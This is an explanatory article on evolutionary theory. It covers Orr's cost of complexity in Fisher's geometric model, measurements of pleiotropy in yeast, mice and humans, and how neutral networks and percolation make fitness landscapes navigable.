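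In Orr's model, complex organisms adapt more slowly even if their mutations are smaller. Adaptation is fastest when *x* is a little over 0.9, whatever the number of traits (*n*), so the best mutation size shrinks as traits are added. It is about 19 percent of the distance to the optimum with 100 traits, and about 4 percent with 2,500. If every organism had mutations of its own best size, the speed of adaptation would fall as 1/*n*², because complex organisms would need smaller mutations.

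Added traits also slow adaptation more as a population approaches the optimum. If mutations stay the same size while the remaining distance shrinks, *x* rises. In an organism with many traits, only about one mutation in 740 helps once *x* reaches 3. That point comes 1.7 mutation lengths from the optimum with 100 traits, and 8.3 lengths from it with 2,500. With 4 traits, mutations help more often than that until the organism is about half a mutation length from the optimum. Closer than that, every mutation of that size overshoots. A complex organism may therefore seem to have stopped improving well short of the optimum, even though helpful mutations remain possible.

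Orr's result compares organisms whose mutations have the same phenotypic size, and covers only the speed of adaptation. According to the blogger senecio7's 2012 notes on the paper, Orr accepted that complexity may have ecological advantages that more than make up for slower adaptation.

### When mutations change only some traits

Orr followed Fisher in assuming that every mutation changes every trait, which biologists call universal pleiotropy. Yet most mutations that researchers have measured detectably affected only a small share of traits. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, points out that if this share is the same in simple and complex organisms, Orr's formula still predicts that complex organisms adapt more slowly, though by a smaller margin.

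In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) divided the traits into modules and let each mutation change only the traits in one module. They thought this might remove the cost, because a mutation could then improve one part of the organism without disturbing the others. Modularity helped only to a limited extent, and they concluded that Orr's finding was robust. In notes on the paper, senecio7 (2012) adds that a cost of at least 1/*n* always remained, and that modularity sometimes slowed adaptation.

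For example, suppose an organism has 100 traits, only one of which is wrong, and each mutation changes a single trait by a tenth of the distance to the optimum. Only one mutation in 200 changes the wrong trait in the right direction, but these mutations go straight towards the optimum, so adaptation is about 2.4 times as fast as under universal pleiotropy. It is still about 21 times slower than in the organism with four traits, because most mutations change traits that were already right.

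If all 100 traits are equally far from their optima, half of all mutations help. But each helpful mutation improves only one trait, so it gives a small advantage and usually disappears by chance. Adaptation is then about 40 percent slower than under universal pleiotropy, where one mutation can improve many traits at once.

The limit of 1/*n* comes from geometry. For very small mutations, the speed of adaptation depends on the average of cos² *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between a mutation and the direction of the optimum. For any *n* axes at right angles, the values of cos² *θ* add up to 1, so their average is 1/*n*. The average is the same whether mutations change one trait at a time or point in random directions. Adaptation could exceed this limit only if mutations tended to point towards the optimum, which random mutations do not.

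Welch and Waxman showed that the cost of complexity persists under changes to the model, but they also noted that there was little evidence on whether it exists in nature.

### When complex organisms have larger mutations

Orr compared mutations of the same total size, which have a smaller effect on each trait in organisms with more traits. Other theorists keep the typical effect on each trait the same, so the total size of a mutation grows as √*n*, where *n* is the number of traits. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher did not discuss how likely mutations of different sizes are, so his model doesn't settle which assumption is right.

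The choice makes a large difference. Suppose mutations in an organism with 100 traits are a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum. If the effect on each trait is constant, mutations in an organism with 4 traits are a fiftieth as long as that distance. The simple organism then adapts just 2.3 times as fast as the complex one, compared with 51 times in Orr's version.

Larger mutations lose their advantage as traits are added, because they increasingly overshoot the optimum. With 1,000 traits and the same effect per trait, mutations are about a third as long as the distance to the optimum, and fewer than one in three million is beneficial.

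Orr preferred his version for a biological reason. If each trait changes by an independent random amount, nearly all mutations in a complex organism have about the same total size. With 100 traits, almost every mutation is between 8 and 12 times as large as the typical effect on one trait. According to senecio7's notes, Orr thought this unrealistic because small mutations would be very rare, whereas biologists usually assume they are the most common.

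Zhang describes both versions with one formula, in which the total size of a mutation is proportional to *n*^*b*. Orr's version has *b* = 0, and a constant effect per trait means *b* = 0.5. If *b* is above 0.5, mutations that affect more traits also have larger effects on each of them, and adaptation is fastest at an intermediate number of traits. Zhang cites estimates of *b* of about 0.60 in yeast and 0.72 in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. These estimates make a constant total size doubtful as a general rule, but they compare mutations within a species, so they do not show that mutations are larger in species with more traits.

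### When the optimum moves

In Orr's model the optimum is fixed, but real environments often change gradually. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, studied populations that follow a steadily moving optimum. They found that complex organisms adapt through larger steps than simple ones, the opposite of the result for a fixed optimum.

The typical effect of a mutation on each trait was constant in this study, so the total size of new mutations rose with the number of traits. These larger steps do not mean that complex organisms adapt faster. When the environment changes slowly, a population can easily keep up, and it adapts at the pace of the environment. When the environment changes quickly, the supply of helpful mutations limits adaptation, and the population falls far behind the optimum. If complexity slows adaptation, a complex organism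 should fall further behind. In the simulations, some populations died out when the optimum moved too fast.

A different problem arises if there is more than one optimum. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* models two parties, such as a parent and its offspring, that benefit from different values of the same trait. In the model, the conflict over that trait also keeps the other traits away from their best values, even though the two parties agree about those. The average error in each trait stays about the same as traits are added, so the total distance from the optimum grows as √*n*. This loss of fitness is lasting, unlike the slower adaptation in Orr's model.

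Orr's assumption that helpful mutations arise one at a time may also fail. Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions*, make the same assumption and cite supporting evidence from protein evolution. But they say it is unclear how much adaptation depends on new mutations. A population that already holds many useful variants can adapt without new ones, and the formula for progress per new mutation doesn't describe that process.

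### More traits need not mean more peaks

Hwang, Park and Krug (2017), in *Genotypic Complexity of Fisher's Geometric Model*, show that organisms with many traits do not necessarily have rugged fitness landscapes. They gave each of *L* mutations a fixed effect on the traits, assumed that the effects add up, and studied the fitness of all 2^*L* combinations.

Even one trait can produce several peaks. Suppose an organism's body temperature is one degree too low. One mutation raises it by 1.1 degrees and another by 1.2 degrees. Either mutation alone brings the temperature close to its best value, but together they make it 1.3 degrees too high, which is worse than where it started. The genotype landscape therefore has two peaks, even though the trait landscape has only one. The yeast mutations in *MTH1* and the transporter genes follow the same pattern.

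For two random mutations, this kind of conflict becomes rarer as traits are added. Hwang, Park and Krug calculated that the chance of reciprocal sign epistasis is about

(2*x*²/π*n*) × exp(−*x*²)

With *x* held at 0.5, this is about 1.2 percent for 10 traits and 0.12 percent for 100. The percentage falls because two random mutations in a space with many dimensions point in almost unrelated directions, so they seldom overshoot together.

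We can infer little about a whole genome from a pair of mutations, because combinations of many mutations can get much closer to the optimum, where most additional changes overshoot. The expected number of peaks usually grows exponentially with the number of mutations, *L*. If *L* is much larger than the number of traits, which the authors consider realistic, the growth rate is almost the same for any number of traits, including one.

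If the number of traits grows in proportion to *L*, more traits produce more peaks when the original organism is very far from the optimum. Over a substantial range of shorter distances, they produce fewer, because the sideways effects of mutations keep combinations of mutations from getting close to the optimum. These results depend on the assumption that mutations' effects on traits add up. The paper also cites a comparison of such models with several data sets, which raised doubts about how widely the models apply to real genotypes.

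Extra traits may even help a population stuck at a local optimum. senecio7's notes on Welch and Waxman include the suggestion that a new trait might give such a population a new direction in which to improve. Fisher's model cannot show this benefit because it has no local optimum to escape from.

### Can pleiotropy preserve the best genotype?

In 1998, David Waxman and Joel Peck described a possible benefit of genes that affect many traits. They modelled an infinite population in which mutation keeps producing slightly different versions of a gene and selection removes the worse ones. If the gene affects one or two traits, the population ends up with versions close to the best one, but almost none of it has exactly the best version. If the gene affects three or more traits, a substantial share of the population can have exactly the best version.

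This is because versions of the gene close to the optimum become rarer as traits are added. The number of possible versions at a distance *r* from the optimum is proportional to *r*^(*n* − 1), where *n* is now the number of traits the gene affects. Selection against these versions is proportional to *r*², so they persist for a time proportional to 1/*r*². When the gene affects one or two traits, there are enough long-lived versions near the optimum to crowd out the best one, but with three or more traits there are too few.

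Coppersmith, Blank and Kadanoff confirmed this result in *Analysis of a Population Genetics Model with Mutation, Selection, and Pleiotropy* and found that it also requires a low enough mutation rate. For mutations much larger than selection tolerates, they calculated the exact share of the population that has the best version of a gene. If 1 percent of offspring carry a mutation and a typical mutation is about ten times the width of the fitness peak, that share is about 99 percent for a gene that affects three traits.

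This benefit concerns whether a population keeps its gains, not how quickly it makes them. The same result can also look like an obstacle. In *Complexity Matters* (1998), Günter Wagner compared it to freezing and suggested that it could help explain why some features of body plans hardly change, though he warned that it might be an artefact of the model. Coppersmith and colleagues looked in DNA databases for a link between pleiotropy and variation, but their results were inconclusive.

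### Effective dimension

The cost of complexity depends on *n*, but counting an organism's traits is a poor way to estimate *n*, because some traits vary together and others hardly affect fitness. In Fisher's model, the effective dimension is the number of equally important, independent traits that would produce the same behaviour as the actual traits.

Orr suggested that his model could define such a number. Adaptation is fastest when *r*√*n*/2*z* is about 0.93, so *n* could be calculated from the mutation size that gives the fastest adaptation. For example, if the best mutations were 37 percent as long as the distance to the optimum, the organism would behave as if it had about 25 traits, even if a biologist had measured 300. This is mainly a thought experiment, because the best mutation size is hard to find in a real population.

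A more practical definition starts from how unevenly mutation and selection act in different directions. For each independent direction *i*, let *λ*ᵢ be the variance of mutational effects in that direction multiplied by the strength of selection against them. The effective dimension is then

*n*ₑ = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + … + *λ*ₙ²)

If all the values are equal, *n*ₑ equals *n*. If 10 of 100 directions have a value of 1 and the other 90 have a value of 0.01, *n*ₑ is only about 12. In an organism at its optimum, *n*ₑ determines how much the harm from mutations varies relative to the average harm. When there are few effective dimensions, many mutations do almost no harm and a few do a lot, but as the number grows, most mutations come to do a similar amount. Researchers can therefore estimate the effective dimension from the fitness effects of mutations, without listing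 any traits.

However, one effective number may not describe everything about an organism. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (2017) defines a similar number for the genetic variants that affect one human trait, such as height. It is the number of traits, each as important to fitness as the one under study, that would produce the observed strength of selection on the variants. This approach usually works even when mutation and selection act unevenly. It fails if selection acts mainly on a few traits and the trait under study contributes very little to that selection.

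Under Orr's model, a new trait slows adaptation when it adds an independent way for mutations to do harm. Traits that vary together with existing ones, or that hardly matter for fitness, slow it very little.

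## How many traits does one mutation change?

Orr assumed that every mutation changes every trait. Biologists have since tested this by disabling genes and counting the traits that change, and by tracing inherited differences to regions of the genome. Most genes detectably affect only a few percent of the traits measured, although weaker effects may have gone unnoticed. Mutations that affect more traits seem to have larger total effects, which would weaken Orr's cost of complexity and could reverse it over some range.

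### Two ways to count

The more direct method is to disable one gene at a time and compare each mutant with normal organisms on a fixed list of traits. Because the mutant differs by one known change, researchers can attribute any consistent difference to that gene. But disabling a gene is an extreme mutation, and many mutations leave part of a gene's function intact. *The many faces of pleiotropy* (Paaby and Rockman, 2013) argues that biologists use "pleiotropy" in several senses, and that this has confused attempts to measure it.

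A gene can affect many traits even if its product does only one job. For example, the yeast gene *HIS7* makes an enzyme with a single catalytic activity, but the cell uses that enzyme to make both the amino acid histidine and some of the building blocks of DNA. According to Zhang, yeast genes that affect growth in many environments have no more molecular functions than other genes but take part in more cellular processes.

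The second method uses genetic differences that already exist. *Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the 'cost of complexity'* (Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues, 2008) studied mice descended from a cross between a line bred for large size and a line bred for small size. Each descendant inherits a different mixture of the two lines' chromosomes. If mice with the large line's version of some region tend to have longer thigh bones, that region probably contains a gene that affects the thigh bone. The data covered 1,040 mice, 471 genetic markers and 70 skeletal traits. The study identified 120 such regions. Half of them affected six traits or fewer, and only four affected more than 25.

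Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, used the first method. They analysed existing measurements of yeast, nematodes and mice in which researchers had deleted or silenced single genes. Zhang's review sets these results beside several mapping studies:

| Organism and traits | Method | Traits measured | Median number affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
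| Yeast, cell shape | disabled genes | 279 | 7 | 2.5% |
| Yeast, growth in different environments | disabled genes | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Yeast, physiology | disabled genes | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Nematode, early embryo | silenced genes | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| Mouse, body form and physiology | disabled genes | 308 | 6 | 2% |
| Mouse, skeleton | mapped regions | 70 | 6 | 9% |
| Stickleback, body shape | mapped regions | 54 | 1 | 2% |
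| *Arabidopsis*, ecological traits | mapped variants | 144 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Human, diseases and other traits | mapped genes | 558 | 5 | 0.9% |

In every case, most genes affect few traits and a few genes affect many. The two human genes with the widest effects, *TNXB* and *ATF6B*, were each associated with 123 of the 558 traits. The human median leaves out genes with no detected effect, so the median for all genes would be lower.

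A larger set of mouse mutants gives similar results. *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome* compares how strongly selection removes changes to a gene with the gene's pleiotropy, using 3,268 lines of mice, each with one gene disabled. About 11 percent of the lines differed from normal mice in none of the tests, 19 percent in one, and 69 percent in more than one. Most genes are therefore pleiotropic in the weak sense of affecting at least two traits, though most affected only a small share of the traits.

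Wang and colleagues also found that the effects cluster. They drew networks linking each gene to the traits it affected, and compared them with random networks that had the same number of links per gene and per trait. The real networks were more modular by dozens of standard deviations, meaning that a gene that affected one trait in a cluster was likely to affect others in the same cluster. Overlapping measurements may account for some of this, because a gene that makes a cell longer will usually increase its area too.

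### Are mutations with more effects larger?

Wagner and colleagues concluded that complex organisms do not suffer a cost of complexity, partly because most mutations affect few traits. That reason is not enough on its own, because Welch and Waxman showed that the cost persists even when each mutation changes only one module. Wagner and colleagues also gave a stronger reason. They found that mutations affecting more traits did not have smaller effects on each trait, although they would if every mutation had the same total size.

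They measured the total size *T* of a region's effects as a straight-line distance, from the effects *A* on each of the *N* traits it changed:

*T* = √(*A*₁² + *A*₂² + … + *A*_N²)

Orr's version of Fisher's model holds *T* constant. If the effect on each trait is constant instead, *T* grows as √*N*. In the mice, *T* grew almost in proportion to *N*, so regions that affected more traits also had larger effects on each of them.

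Hermisson and McGregor (2008) objected in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data* that one region might contain several mutations. The regions spanned 3 to 50 centimorgans, a unit of distance along the chromosome, which is long enough to include many genes. Suppose a region contains two mutations that each shift 20 traits by one unit, and 12 of those traits are the same. The region then appears to affect 28 traits, with 16 shifted by one unit and 12 by two. Its total effect is √(16 + 48) = 8, whereas a single mutation that shifted 28 traits by one unit would have a total effect of only 5.3. The region therefore seems to affect each trait unusually strongly, although neither mutation does.

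In their reply, Wagner and his co-authors calculated that, for this explanation to hold, mutations in the four regions with the most effects would have to affect about 19 traits each on average. This was unlikely given how few traits most regions affected. But they accepted that their data could not rule it out, and that a constant effect per trait was a reasonable assumption until finer mapping was available. In a later study of unusually large mice from Gough Island, *Genetics of evolved load resistance in the skeletons of unusually large mice*, it was also difficult to distinguish one gene with many effects from several neighbouring genes.

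Both sides agreed that the mouse data were evidence against a constant total size. Hermisson and McGregor also accepted that their objection did not undermine the finding of low pleiotropy, because a single mutation can affect no more traits than the region that contains it.

Wang and colleagues' yeast data avoid this problem because each strain lacks one known gene. These data gave the yeast estimate of 0.60 for *b*, the exponent that relates a mutation's total size to the number of traits it affects. The margin of error is 0.01, so the estimate is clearly above the 0.5 expected if the effect per trait were constant.

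### An intermediate optimum

The value of *b* changes Orr's prediction. For a population at a distance *z* from the optimum, his formula makes the speed of adaptation proportional to (*r*²/*n*) × *M*(*x*), where *M*(*x*) falls as mutations of size *r* become more likely to overshoot. If *r* = *a* × *n*^*b*, with *a* a constant, the formula becomes

speed ∝ *n*^(2*b* − 1) × *M*(*x*), where *x* = *a* *n*^(*b* + ½) / 2*z*

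If *b* is below 0.5, both factors fall as traits are added. If *b* is 0.5, the first factor is constant, and only overshooting slows adaptation. If *b* is above 0.5, the first factor rises with *n* while the second falls, so adaptation is fastest at an intermediate number of traits.

The following values assume that *a* is 0.1 percent of the distance to the optimum:

| Value of *b* | 10 traits | 100 traits | 1,000 traits |
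|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Orr) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 (constant effect per trait) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 (the yeast estimate) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.38 |

With *b* = 0.6, adaptation is fastest at about 130 traits, but this number depends on how far the population is from its optimum. Once the population has covered nine-tenths of the distance, the same mutations are ten times as large relative to the distance left, and the best number of traits falls to about 17. Complexity could therefore help a population that is far from its optimum and slow it down as it gets closer.

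Zhang points out that the best number of traits is highest when *b* is between 0.56 and 0.79, a range that includes the estimates for yeast and *Arabidopsis*. He concludes that complexity slows adaptation much less than Orr calculated and may even promote it. But he says nobody knows whether real organisms have more or less pleiotropy than the best amount, so it remains unclear whether complexity helps or hinders adaptation.

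These estimates come from within single species, whereas Orr compared species, and this is still the larger gap in the argument. *Evolution of the Genotype-to-Phenotype Map and the Cost of Pleiotropy in Mammals* (Porto, Schmelter and colleagues, 2016) compares the genetics of skull traits in the gray short-tailed opossum and a second mammal, and notes that such comparisons between species are rare.

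### Effects too small to detect

All of these studies count only statistically significant effects. In *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, Hill and Zhang (2012) argued that the counts may therefore be a poor measure of how many traits a gene affects. (This is Xu-Sheng Zhang, not Jianzhi Zhang, who wrote the review.) They modelled genomes in which every gene affects every trait, but by varying amounts, and got results similar to the experimental ones, including the apparent modularity.

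A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a gene affects all 100 traits in a study, and its effects follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the measurement error. If the researchers accept only results that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand, they will detect about 2 of the 100 effects. For a gene with effects three times as large, they will detect about 30. In a range of such genes, most with weak effects, many would seem to affect few traits and a few would seem to affect many, as in the data.

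The same limit can distort the estimate of *b*. In this example, the detected effects of the stronger gene are also larger on average. Comparing the two genes gives *b* = 0.61, even though both affect every trait. Detection limits alone can therefore produce a value above 0.5. The result is so close to the yeast estimate only because of the numbers chosen.

The yeast data have some of the features this explanation needs. Wang and colleagues found that, for most gene deletions, the effects on the 279 traits followed a bell curve centred near zero. The curve was wider for some genes than for others, and deleting those genes significantly affected more traits. Human data have a similar pattern. *Highly pleiotropic variants of human traits are enriched in genomic regions* reports that variants associated with more traits had larger average effects, although the number of traits explained only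 7 percent of the variation in effect size.

Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues reported in *Scaling pleiotropic effects with organismal complexity* that the total effect in the mice still rose with the number of traits after they corrected for detection limits and correlations between traits. This supports their case against a constant total effect but doesn't establish that *b* is above 0.5.

Studies with more statistical power do find many weak effects. *HOPS* scored 767,057 human genetic variants for pleiotropy and found far more than chance would produce. Most of the excess came from variants whose effects were too weak to pass the usual threshold. The study attributes the widespread pleiotropy to the very large number of variants that affect each human trait. In the 2017 omnigenic model, very many genes likewise affect each trait.

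If many genes affect each trait, the average gene must affect many traits. For example, if a tenth of all genes affect each trait, the average gene affects a tenth of all traits. The median gene could still affect far fewer if a few genes with very wide effects raise the average.

Zhang replies that universal pleiotropy is not a scientific hypothesis, because its defenders can always say that a study was too small to detect the missing effects. He proposes asking instead which effects are large enough for selection to act on. Selection can outweigh random drift only if an effect changes fitness by more than about 1/*N*ₑ, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. In a vertebrate with an *N*ₑ of 100,000, the threshold is 0.001 percent of fitness. A 1 percent change in an unimportant trait may affect fitness by less than this,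 and then it has no evolutionary importance even if researchers can measure it.

The reply also shows that the counts can miss effects large enough for selection to act on. Suppose a 1 percent change in a trait changes fitness by 0.1 percent, in a species with an *N*ₑ of one million. Selection can then act on a change of 0.001 percent in the trait, which almost no experiment could detect. So we cannot tell from the data how many traits a mutation changes by an amount that matters to evolution.

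Studies of disabled genes also miss lethal mutations, because the organism dies before anyone can measure its traits. Zhang and Wagner argued that lethal deletions are uninformative because they cannot contribute to evolution. Paaby and Rockman replied that mutations with effects too broad for the organism to survive are the ones that show pleiotropy constraining evolution. Leaving them out makes genes look less pleiotropic than they are.

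Correlations between traits can also distort the count. Zhang says researchers usually count every trait they measure unless it is perfectly correlated with another, so the lengths of the left and right arms count as two traits. If each pair of the 70 skeletal traits had a correlation of 0.3, the skeleton's effective dimension would be only about 10.

The cost of complexity depends more on how mutation size differs between simple and complex species than on whether the typical mutation affects 2 percent of traits or all of them. In the earlier examples, letting each mutation change one trait instead of all 100 altered the speed of adaptation far less than increasing the number of traits from 4 to 100 did.

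### Do genes with many effects adapt less?

If pleiotropy hinders adaptation, genes that affect many traits should change more slowly over evolutionary time. Zhang's review reports this pattern in yeast, where the proteins of more pleiotropic genes accumulate fewer changes even after accounting for gene activity, the best predictor of how fast a protein evolves.

In the mouse study, the correlation between pleiotropy and constraint was 0.64. Counting only broad categories of trait raised it to 0.70, so the result does not come from counting closely related traits several times. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (2025) finds that highly pleiotropic human genes are also under stronger constraint. These genes are active in more tissues, and their proteins interact with more partners.

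These correlations may partly reflect the detection problem. Disabling an important gene tends to have large effects, which are easier to detect in many traits, so importance alone could make a gene look pleiotropic. Constraint is also mainly evidence that selection removes harmful changes. Selection could remove most of a gene's mutations and still leave some that help a species adapt to a new environment.

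Proteins with more interaction partners evolve more slowly if they bind each partner with a different part of their surface. If they bind every partner with the same part, additional partners don't slow their evolution, because no new part of the surface comes under constraint.

Comparisons of gene activity show more directly that evolution favours mutations with narrow effects. A mutation in the DNA that controls one gene changes that gene's activity, perhaps in only one tissue, whereas a mutation in a protein that controls many genes can change the activity of them all. Zhang reports that differences in gene activity between species come more often from mutations in the DNA that controls a single gene, and that the imbalance grows as species diverge.

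Zhang describes a 2017 study in which Frachon and colleagues mapped 144 ecological traits in *Arabidopsis* and found the strongest signs of recent positive selection in variants that affected an intermediate number of traits, rather than the fewest. The model predicts this pattern when *b* is above 0.5, and the study is the closest thing to a direct test of the intermediate optimum. But it is a single study of one species, and mapping can make several neighbouring mutations look like one.

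Pleiotropy across environments can also hide adaptation. In an experiment by Chen and Zhang, yeast spent 224 generations in each of five growth media in turn. Many mutations spread quickly in one medium and declined sharply in the next. By the end, the yeast had accumulated relatively fewer protein changes than populations kept in a single medium. A slow rate of protein change may therefore mean that a lineage has adapted many times and lost those gains.

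Some of these conflicts disappear as the organism evolves. For example, the yeast gene *PDR17* is useful in one growth medium and harmful in another, and strains adapted to the second medium have reduced the gene's activity there. Qian and colleagues, whose 2012 study Zhang cites, found signs that changes in regulation had eased such conflicts in more than 80 percent of the genes they tested. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* similarly reports that most side effects of disabling a gene do not persist over evolutionary time. Pleiotropy measured in one strain may therefore constrain the species for less time than the measurement suggests.

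## Can evolution find a path through real genotype spaces?

*Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes Sewall Wright's 1932 worry that selection would carry a species to the nearest peak and leave it there, even with innumerable higher peaks elsewhere. The NK model formalizes this problem, but its random numbers leave out the fact that many real genotypes produce the same phenotype. A population can therefore change its genotype without losing fitness, and may get around a valley that way. Biologists have also begun to measure small landscapes completely enough to count the peaks and simulate walks among them.

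### Neutral networks

The best-studied example is RNA, a chain of four kinds of letter (A, C, G and U) that folds when letters in one stretch pair with letters in another. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's shape, which serves as its phenotype. A mutation in an unpaired letter often leaves the shape unchanged. A mutation within a pair can also leave it unchanged, because G pairs with U as well as with C.

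Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) report in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable* that there are 16.8 million RNA sequences of 12 letters but only 58 shapes they can fold into. About 85 percent of the sequences do not fold, and the rest average about 42,000 per shape. If a sequence folds, nearly half of all single mutations leave its shape unchanged.

A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same phenotype, connected by single mutations. According to *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, sequences with the same structure typically form one very large network, in proteins as well as RNA. A population can drift along this network, and each step changes which sequences are one mutation away. For example, a 12-letter sequence has 36 such neighbours. After one neutral step, 33 of the new sequence's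 36 neighbours were previously two mutations away, so a single mutation may now produce a shape that it couldn't before.

### Robustness and evolvability

Robustness is the tendency of a phenotype to stay the same when the genotype mutates. It seems to conflict with evolvability, because mutations that change nothing give selection nothing to work with. In 2008 Andreas Wagner (not Günter Wagner, who studied pleiotropy in mice) argued that this conflict exists for single genotypes but disappears for phenotypes. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* sets out his definitions:

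| | Robustness | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| One genotype | Share of its neighbours that have the same phenotype | Number of other phenotypes among its neighbours |
| One phenotype | Average robustness of all genotypes that produce it | Number of other phenotypes one mutation away from any of those genotypes |

Across RNA sequences, Wagner found that the more robust ones had fewer other shapes next to them. Across shapes, he found the opposite.

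Suppose a million sequences produce shape A, and 90 of each sequence's 300 neighbours also have shape A. A billion sequences produce shape B, and 150 of each one's 300 neighbours share it. Each B sequence is more robust than an A sequence, with 150 neighbours of a different shape rather than 210. But all the B sequences together have 150 billion links to other shapes, while the A sequences have 210 million. Many links lead to the same few shapes, so the number of different shapes grows much more slowly than the number of links, but it still tends to be higher for B. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) finds the same pattern in biomorphs, the computer-drawn creatures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate selection.

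This argument counts everything next to a neutral network, but a population will find only part of it. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* points out that the argument leaves out the dynamics of evolution. A population occupies only a small part of a large network, and *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes work in which populations gather at the best-connected genotypes, where fewer mutations produce anything new. Some shapes are also far easier to find than others. For RNA sequences of 30 letters made only of G and C, *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that about a tenth of the shapes account for over 93 percent of the sequences. A drifting population will mostly come across these common shapes, even if a rare one would be fitter.

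### When viable genotypes join up

In 1997 Sergey Gavrilets and Janko Gravner studied when viable genotypes form a network that extends through the whole genotype space. In their simplest model, each genotype is viable with probability *p*, independently of the others. They ignored fitness differences among viable genotypes, so the landscape is a flat surface with holes in it. Gavrilets explains in *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes* that populations can diverge on such a "holey" landscape without crossing any valley.

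Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets explain the result in *Percolation on fitness landscapes*. A viable genotype with *n* neighbours has about *pn* viable ones. Each of those leads to about *pn* more, and so on, like a family tree. If *pn* is below 1, the tree dies out and the network stays small. If *pn* is above 1, the tree can keep growing, and many such trees merge into one giant network. The threshold is therefore

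*p* ≈ 1/*n*

An RNA molecule with 100 sites has 300 neighbours, because each site can change in three ways. The threshold for useful sequences to form a giant network is therefore near 1/300 of all sequences, so the network can exist even if more than 99 percent of sequences are useless.

The chance *δ* that a tree dies out satisfies *δ* = exp(*pn*(*δ* − 1)), and the giant network contains a share 1 − *δ* of the viable genotypes. If one RNA sequence in 150 is viable, *pn* is 2 and the network contains about 80 percent of the viable sequences. If one in 100 is viable, it contains about 94 percent. For the network to contain every viable genotype when each gene has two variants, over half of all genotypes would have to be viable, which Gravner and colleagues consider unrealistic.

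Adding sites lowers the threshold, but it probably also lowers the share of viable genotypes, and could lower that share much faster, so the argument may not favour large genomes. Suppose a sequence has ten segments that must all work, and a tenth of each segment's variants work. Only one sequence in ten billion is then viable, which is far below the threshold for any sequence of ordinary length.

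In this example, the viable sequences are rare, but they are all connected if the working variants of each segment form a connected network, because a population can then change one segment at a time. If the viable sequences were instead scattered at random, nearly all of them would be isolated. Whether paths exist in a large genome therefore depends on how viable genotypes cluster, which the random model leaves out.

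### Paths in models of folding

Greenbury and colleagues looked for paths in models that include such clustering. They assigned a random fitness to each shape and zero fitness to sequences that do not fold, then picked a starting shape and a target shape at random. They searched for a series of single mutations that led from the start to the target without ever lowering fitness. The map's navigability is the share of pairs with such a path.

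Besides RNA, they studied simple models of proteins, in which a chain of two kinds of building block folds on a grid. In some models the folded chain has to fill a square or a cube, and in others it can take any form. Their results can be set beside the threshold from the random model:

| Model | Sequences that fold | Threshold, 1/*n* | Sequences per shape | Navigability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, 12 letters | 14.6% | 2.8% | 42,000 | 0.966 |
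| RNA, 15 letters | 35.0% | 2.2% | 870,000 | 0.978 |
| Protein, 5 × 5 square | 18.4% | 4.0% | 11,000 | 0.995 |
| Protein, 3 × 3 × 3 cube | 6.1% | 3.7% | 160 | 0.669 |
| Protein, 20 blocks, any form | 2.4% | 5.0% | 5 | 0.004 |
| Protein, 25 blocks, any form | 2.3% | 4.0% | 7 | 0.013 |

Only the two models below the threshold lack paths. This may be partly a coincidence, because those models also have the fewest sequences per shape, and their viable sequences are not scattered at random. In the 20-block model, a sequence that folds has an average of two neighbours with its own shape, whereas random scatter would give it an average of about 0.5 viable neighbours of any shape.

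To test the effect of clustering, Greenbury and colleagues swapped shapes between sequences at random. This kept the number of sequences per shape the same, but navigability fell from 0.97 to 0.38 for 12-letter RNA and from 0.67 to zero for the protein cube. Navigability also fell sharply when they allowed only some sites to mutate. In these models, extra sites open paths around valleys, the opposite of what the complexity catastrophe would suggest.

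These results depend on the assumption that all sequences with the same shape are equally fit. In a living cell, two RNA molecules with the same shape may differ slightly in how well they work. In a large population, selection can act on very small differences, so it would act against some of the steps treated here as neutral.

### Ridges or valleys?

Østman and Adami, in *Predicting Evolution and Visualizing High–dimensional Fitness Landscapes*, dispute the claim that peaks vanish into connected ridges in many dimensions. They counted peaks in NK landscapes with *K* = 8 and 21 to 30 genes, and found that peaks increased exponentially with the number of genes. But this is a weak test of Gavrilets's argument. Fitness in the NK model is an average of random decimals, so two neighbours practically never have exactly the same fitness, and exactly neutral ridges cannot appear however many genes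 there are. A fairer test would treat small differences in fitness as neutral.

Their other objection is that a population may not use a ridge even if one exists. They simulated populations of 100 individuals that could reach a target genotype either through a valley, with two mutations and a 30 percent loss of fitness on the way, or along a neutral ridge, with four mutations. Each run stopped when the first individual reached the target. Unless mutations were very rare, populations often crossed the valley. The outcome would depend on the number and length of the ridges, and this simulation had one ridge, twice as long as the valley route.

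A population can cross a valley in two ways. In a small population, drift may spread the harmful first mutation through the whole population before the second arises. In a large population, as in the three-gene NK example, a short-lived carrier of the first mutation can acquire the second, and both then spread together.

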